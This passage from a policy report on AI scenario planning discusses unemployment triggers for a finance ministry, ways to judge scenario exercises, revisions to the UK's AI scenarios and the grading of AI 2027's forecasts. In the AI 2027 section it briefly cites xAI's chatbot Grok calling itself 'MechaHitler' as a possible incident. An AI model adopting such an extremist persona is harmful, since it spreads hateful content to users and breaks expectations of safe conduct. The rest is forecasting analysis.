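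Data also take time to collect. If the survey results arrive six months late, the ministry must act in mid-2027 on a reading from the start of that year, which is 2.6% in the extreme scenario. AI's share of work also passes 2.6% in the modest scenario, in mid-2028, so a trigger set at that level would go off in every scenario and be nearly useless. How fast the share rises is a better guide than its level, but the scenarios differ by only about a percentage point over those first six months, and existing measures of AI use disagree by more than that.

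Shortening the preparation would help more than refining the threshold. The ministry could pass the legislation and build the software now, leaving six months of work for later. It could then wait for the reading from the start of 2028 and set the trigger at 7%. The modest scenario doesn't reach that level by 2030, and the substantial one reaches it a year after the extreme one.

How many false alarms to accept depends on what they cost. Suppose preparation saves £20 billion if mass unemployment comes, and the chance of that is 12.6%, the imaginary official's figure from the previous section. The ministry watches two signs, each of which appears in 80% of futures with mass unemployment and 20% of those without it. The signs are independent within each group. McCaslin and colleagues note that, in forecasting questions, requiring both of two conditions turns weak signals into a stronger one,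 while accepting either catches more of the relevant cases.

| When the ministry acts | Crises caught | False alarms when no crisis is coming | Average gain if preparing costs £5bn | Average gain if it costs £1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign appears | 96% | 36% | £0.2bn | £2.0bn |
| One chosen sign appears | 80% | 20% | £0.6bn | £1.7bn |
| Both signs appear | 64% | 4% | £1.0bn | £1.5bn |

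If preparing is expensive, the ministry should wait for both signs, even though it would miss more than a third of crises. If preparing is cheap, it should act on either sign and accept the embarrassment of false alarms. Nearly two thirds of alarms from a single sign would be false, but the average benefit of acting on them would still exceed the cost in both cases. Ministers should hear this before the first false alarm, because afterwards they may be tempted to switch the system off.

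A pathway for the ministry might begin with a small retraining programme and a budget reserve, both of which suit any scenario. Retraining stops working when there are too few vacancies, so a falling ratio of vacancies to unemployed office workers would trigger an extension of unemployment benefits. Longer benefits become unaffordable if income keeps moving from wages to capital, so a set fall in labour's share of income would trigger a change in what the government taxes. Tax reform is the slowest step, and labour's share is one of the last figures to move, so the ministry should draft the reform long before it expects to need it. A permanent tax cut in 2029 would use up the money for the later steps, so it belongs on the map as a choice that closes routes.

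## Judging how well scenario exercises have worked

A scenario exercise can succeed in three ways. What later happens may fall within the range the scenarios describe, the scenarios may change how people judge the future, or they may lead to better decisions, which is what the finance ministry is paying for. Each needs its own test because an exercise can succeed in one way and fail in another. For example, a set of scenarios can include what later happens but have no effect on decisions because nobody read it.

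### Bracketing what happened

A planner can always pass the bracketing test by making the range wide enough. A range of 0% to 30% annual growth would contain almost any result, but it wouldn't help a ministry decide how much to borrow. A fair test therefore has to penalise wide ranges as well as misses.

Statisticians use the interval score for this. For a range from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α,

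score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each point outside costs 20.

| Range for yearly growth | Score if growth is 3% | Score if growth is 6% | Score if growth is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 30% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1% to 5% | 4 | 24 | 44 |

The narrow range scores better even when it misses by a point, but not when it misses by two. Most scenario sets cannot be scored this way because their writers don't say how confident they are in the range. The UK set is even harder to fault, since the future may include elements of every scenario.

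Another check is how many futures the scenarios left out. In the scenarios by Abdelwahed and colleagues, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that really fought. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only 2.2% of the time, while a list of all 15 would always include them. The result would be impressive if the researchers had written their rules before the wars, but they wrote them afterwards.

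A scenario exercise can be useful even if it misses the actual outcome. *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an exercise is valuable for how it prepares people, for example by helping them recognise early which future they are in. A ministry that has planned for three years of low revenue may cope well with a war that none of its scenarios included.

### Changing how people judge

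People tend to be too sure of their forecasts, and scenarios are supposed to correct this. Paul Schoemaker tested the idea in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) by asking business students for ranges for uncertain quantities before and after they worked with scenarios. Their ranges became wider. He argued that one bias offsets another, because a detailed story makes an unlikely future feel believable and so reduces people's excessive confidence in the future they already expect.

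Wider ranges help only people whose ranges were too narrow. Suppose an official gives ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time but do so only 50% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, making each range 50% wider would raise this to about 69%. For an official whose ranges already contained the truth 90% of the time, the same change would raise the rate to nearly 99% and make the ranges less informative. Researchers have to wait and compare the ranges with the results to tell which has happened, because the change in width alone doesn't show it.

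Another experiment tested framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In a famous example from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% preferred it when the description said that 400 people would die.

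In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared management students who used scenario planning with others who used conventional planning tools. The scenario planners were less affected by framing and did better on the study's measure of decision quality. The experimental comparison makes this useful evidence, but the students had no budget or career at stake, and the study could not show whether the effect would last until a real decision years later.

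In field experiments by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015), experts judging long-range transport investments raised or lowered their opinion of an investment depending on how useful it would be in the scenario they had just considered. That is reasonable if they go on to consider several scenarios, but a ministry could sway its officials by showing them only one. Detailed stories can also inflate probability estimates, so the same workshop could widen participants' ranges and make their probabilities worse. Wright, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Scenario Planning and Foresight*, warn that foresight tools can challenge managers' assumptions but also narrow what they anticipate.

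### Improving decisions

The best-known evidence that scenarios improve decisions is Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil shock. But Shell is only one company, and it was chosen afterwards because its preparation turned out well. Case studies are rarely written about firms that prepared for shocks that didn't happen.

Studies of many companies avoid that problem but have others. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis looked for a link between scenario planning and performance among British water companies and IT consultancies, but described their studies as exploratory. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) compared how well firms' foresight matched their needs in 2008 with the firms' results in 2015. The best-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200% more.

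Those differences are too large to attribute to scenario planning alone. Rohrbeck and Kum measured foresight in general, which includes watching competitors and new technologies. Well-managed firms are also more likely to invest in foresight and to make money. Measuring foresight seven years before profits makes it less likely that high profits in 2015 paid for the foresight, but good management in 2008 could still explain both the foresight and the profits.

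A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, but it would have to be large. Suppose half of a government's big decisions turn out well, and scenario planning would raise that share to 60%. Researchers would need nearly 400 decisions made with scenarios and another 400 made without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would then have to wait years and agree on which decisions had turned out well.

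Reviews of the field have therefore found the evidence weak. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely tests this robustly. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, also found a lack of rigour. Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette (2023), in a review of earlier reviews published in *Futures*, found little evidence about which types of scenario planning work best. Combining reviews cannot fix this, because they mostly draw on the same few studies.

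Computing research has the same gap. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI. It identified five aims, such as learning what people need from a technology and anticipating its risks, but none was to check whether anyone later made a better decision.

Even good scenarios may have no effect on policy. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and concluded that scenarios can fail because they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people or have no secure place in the organisation. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its AI scenarios and that there is regular demand for them. This shows that the scenarios were used, but not that they improved any policy.

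Experiments provide reasonable evidence that scenarios change people's judgements, but the evidence that organisations make better decisions as a result is weak. It is therefore easier for the ministry to justify a cheap exercise tied to a real decision than a large standing programme.

### What three years did to the UK's scenarios

The UK's 2023 scenarios run to 2030, so it is too early to judge them fully. But the Government Office for Science has already rewritten all of them, and an annex to its 2026 report compares the two sets.

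| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Changes in score | Main change in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access 1 to 2; adoption 2 to 1 | AI that needs close supervision becomes AI that writes nearly all code |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability 3 to 1 | The benefits of open models get more attention |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption 3 to 5 | Narrow systems and robots give way to AI that can do most remote work |
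| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety 4 to 1; cooperation 2 to 1 | Limited job losses become widespread displacement |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | – | Augmented Growth, an economic boom, takes its place in the set |

Comparing scores across the two sets is misleading because the office redefined the scales. Wild West scored 3 for capability, with its main advances in generating text, voices and video. Open Frontier scores only 1, even though its AI is more capable and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity.

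The low end of the capability scale was the first part to become outdated. In 2023, the low end for 2030 was AI limited to "call and response" with human oversight. In the AI Disappoints scenario, systems still struggled with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks. Models that can complete 12-hour software tasks are already well past that, so a department that still used AI Disappoints as its cautious case would be planning for AI less capable than the tools its staff already had.

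The assumption about narrow AI has also held up poorly. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, shortages of data and data centres pushed companies towards specialised systems, and robots and self-driving vehicles caused much of the harm to jobs. General-purpose models instead kept improving, and the 2026 version focuses on people who work at computers. This changes who needs help. A retraining plan based on the 2023 version might have prepared drivers for the office jobs that the 2026 version treats as at risk.

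For public finances, the most important change is in the scenario with the most advanced AI. In the 2023 version, net job losses were limited, partly because employers used AI to assist workers and shorten the working week. The later version, Take-Off, has the maximum score for job displacement. No event has proved the earlier version wrong, but a ministry using only the 2023 set would not have tested the combination of extremely capable AI and mass unemployment.

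The Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios also included 15 turning points for 2025, which readers can check before 2030. These can show which scenarios have become less plausible. The share that came true would be a poor measure of how well the exercise worked, because the turning points belong to five different scenarios and most of them should not have happened.

AI Disappoints had an "AI bust" in 2025, with a brief financial crisis. Instead, outside funding for AI companies rose by over 200% that year. The office kept the crash but moved it to 2028 in both of its slow scenarios. The new date may prove right, but if every edition postpones the crash, bad timing will eventually not be enough to explain the misses.

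The office did better with its Wild West scenario, in which authoritarian states began selling capable AI abroad at competitive prices. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of the cost of its Western competitors. In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, developers turned to models that needed less computing power because a conflict had disrupted the supply of chips. Efficient open models arrived without that disruption, so a ministry watching only for a chip shortage would have missed them.

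Other turning points are nearly useless for grading. Competition between leading laboratories was likely to speed up development in almost any future. Readers could argue indefinitely over whether models that reason before answering count as the "major architectural breakthrough" in Knife Edge. Numerical thresholds would have prevented many of these arguments, but none of the 15 turning points has one.

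The office kept its broad drivers but had to rewrite every narrative less than halfway to 2030. Planners working on AI should therefore expect the levels to go out of date well before the list of drivers does.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains dates and figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what happened.

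| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over its closest competitors | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

For numerical measures, they estimate a pace of progress, where 1 means events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the valuation reached $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took about six months to reach it, so a simple calculation puts the pace at about a third.

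Across the combined measures, progress ran at about 65% of the story's pace. The story's final acceleration, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they move this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

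As of July 2026, their team's preliminary estimate of the pace was 75%. The same simple division would put the acceleration between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. An increase of ten percentage points brings its end forward by about half a year, so the graders' method matters.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within each category before combining the categories. They had good reason to do this, since seven related measures should not dominate the grade. The result was about 65%. Someone who instead weighted every prediction equally would get a mean of 75% or a median of 84% from the same data, so the graders' choice made the scenario look less accurate.

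They also had to decide which prediction to grade. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error. The first figure is more informative about the model, but the second is the fairer grade because readers saw the graph.

How much AI speeds up AI research is the hardest measure to check, because the graders had to estimate it themselves. They concluded that progress was behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting date. Revising both the starting and later estimates can be honest, but outsiders have no independent record to check them against.

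Grading the story's text takes even more judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of it on pace, but they acknowledge that some statements were already true when they published them. In the story, late 2025 has no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo list the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok adopted that name, as a possible counterexample. A footnote had limited the claim to behaviour that users did not encourage, and they leave open whether the episode counts. One reader of their post objected that claims about whether a model is aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong.

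This team published its misses and its spreadsheet, but people who grade themselves have reason to be generous, so an outside grader helps. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions in another essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, a practice worth copying because it leaves the grader less discretion next time.

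Grading a scenario also requires comparing it with other forecasts from the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written jointly with the *AI 2027* team and others, examined a separate survey of forecasts. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. So *AI 2027*'s excessive optimism about SWE-bench was common at the time, and its revenue forecast was unusually good. Neither result is much evidence for or against its most distinctive economic claims, such as AI-run factories in 2028.

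### A longer record from energy

In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey looked back at forecasts from the 1970s of American energy use in 2000. Actual use was at the very bottom of the forecast range. Many forecasters had assumed that energy use and GDP would keep growing together, treating a relationship that people could change as if it were fixed. From 1973 to 2000, the economy more than doubled while energy use rose by only about 30%. Scenarios in which greater AI capability automatically brings greater adoption risk the same mistake.

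Scenarios for solar power had the opposite error. In the International Energy Agency's main scenario from 2010, the world would reach 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, but it passed that level around the start of 2015. The agency revised its scenarios every year, yet the new figures were still too low for years. The scenario assumed only policies that governments had already announced, but many readers used it as a forecast. Regular revision is therefore not enough if planners update the starting point but keep the assumption that caused the error.

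Climate researchers have found a good way to tell whether a projection's errors come from its model or its inputs. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with observations, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. In several cases, then, the error came from the inputs rather than the climate model.

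The finance ministry could do the same in 2030 by putting the measured values of AI's reach, diffusion and savings per task into the growth model it used in 2026. If the model then produced the right GDP, the ministry should work on forecasting the model's inputs. If it didn't, better forecasts of AI would not have helped.

### A checklist for a finished exercise

Someone given a finished set of scenarios has to judge it before 2030. These checks show whether the scenarios' accuracy can be tested and whether the set suits a particular decision, but not whether the scenarios are accurate.

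| Check | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | An end date that covers the effects of the decision | "In the coming years" |
| Levels | Definitions that two people would apply in the same way, with the starting date | "High adoption" with no measure |
| Excluded combinations | A list of what the planners removed and why | Four stories and no account of the others |
| Figures | Inputs and equations that let a reader reproduce each number | A growth rate with no calculation behind it |
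| Indicators | Measures with thresholds and dates that would favour one scenario over another | Signs that would appear in every scenario |
| Revision | A date for the next review and a person responsible for it | A promise to keep the scenarios "under review" |

A set of scenarios that fails the check on figures may still be good for a workshop, but the ministry shouldn't put the growth rates from it in a budget. For AI scenarios, a revision date more than a year away is probably too late.
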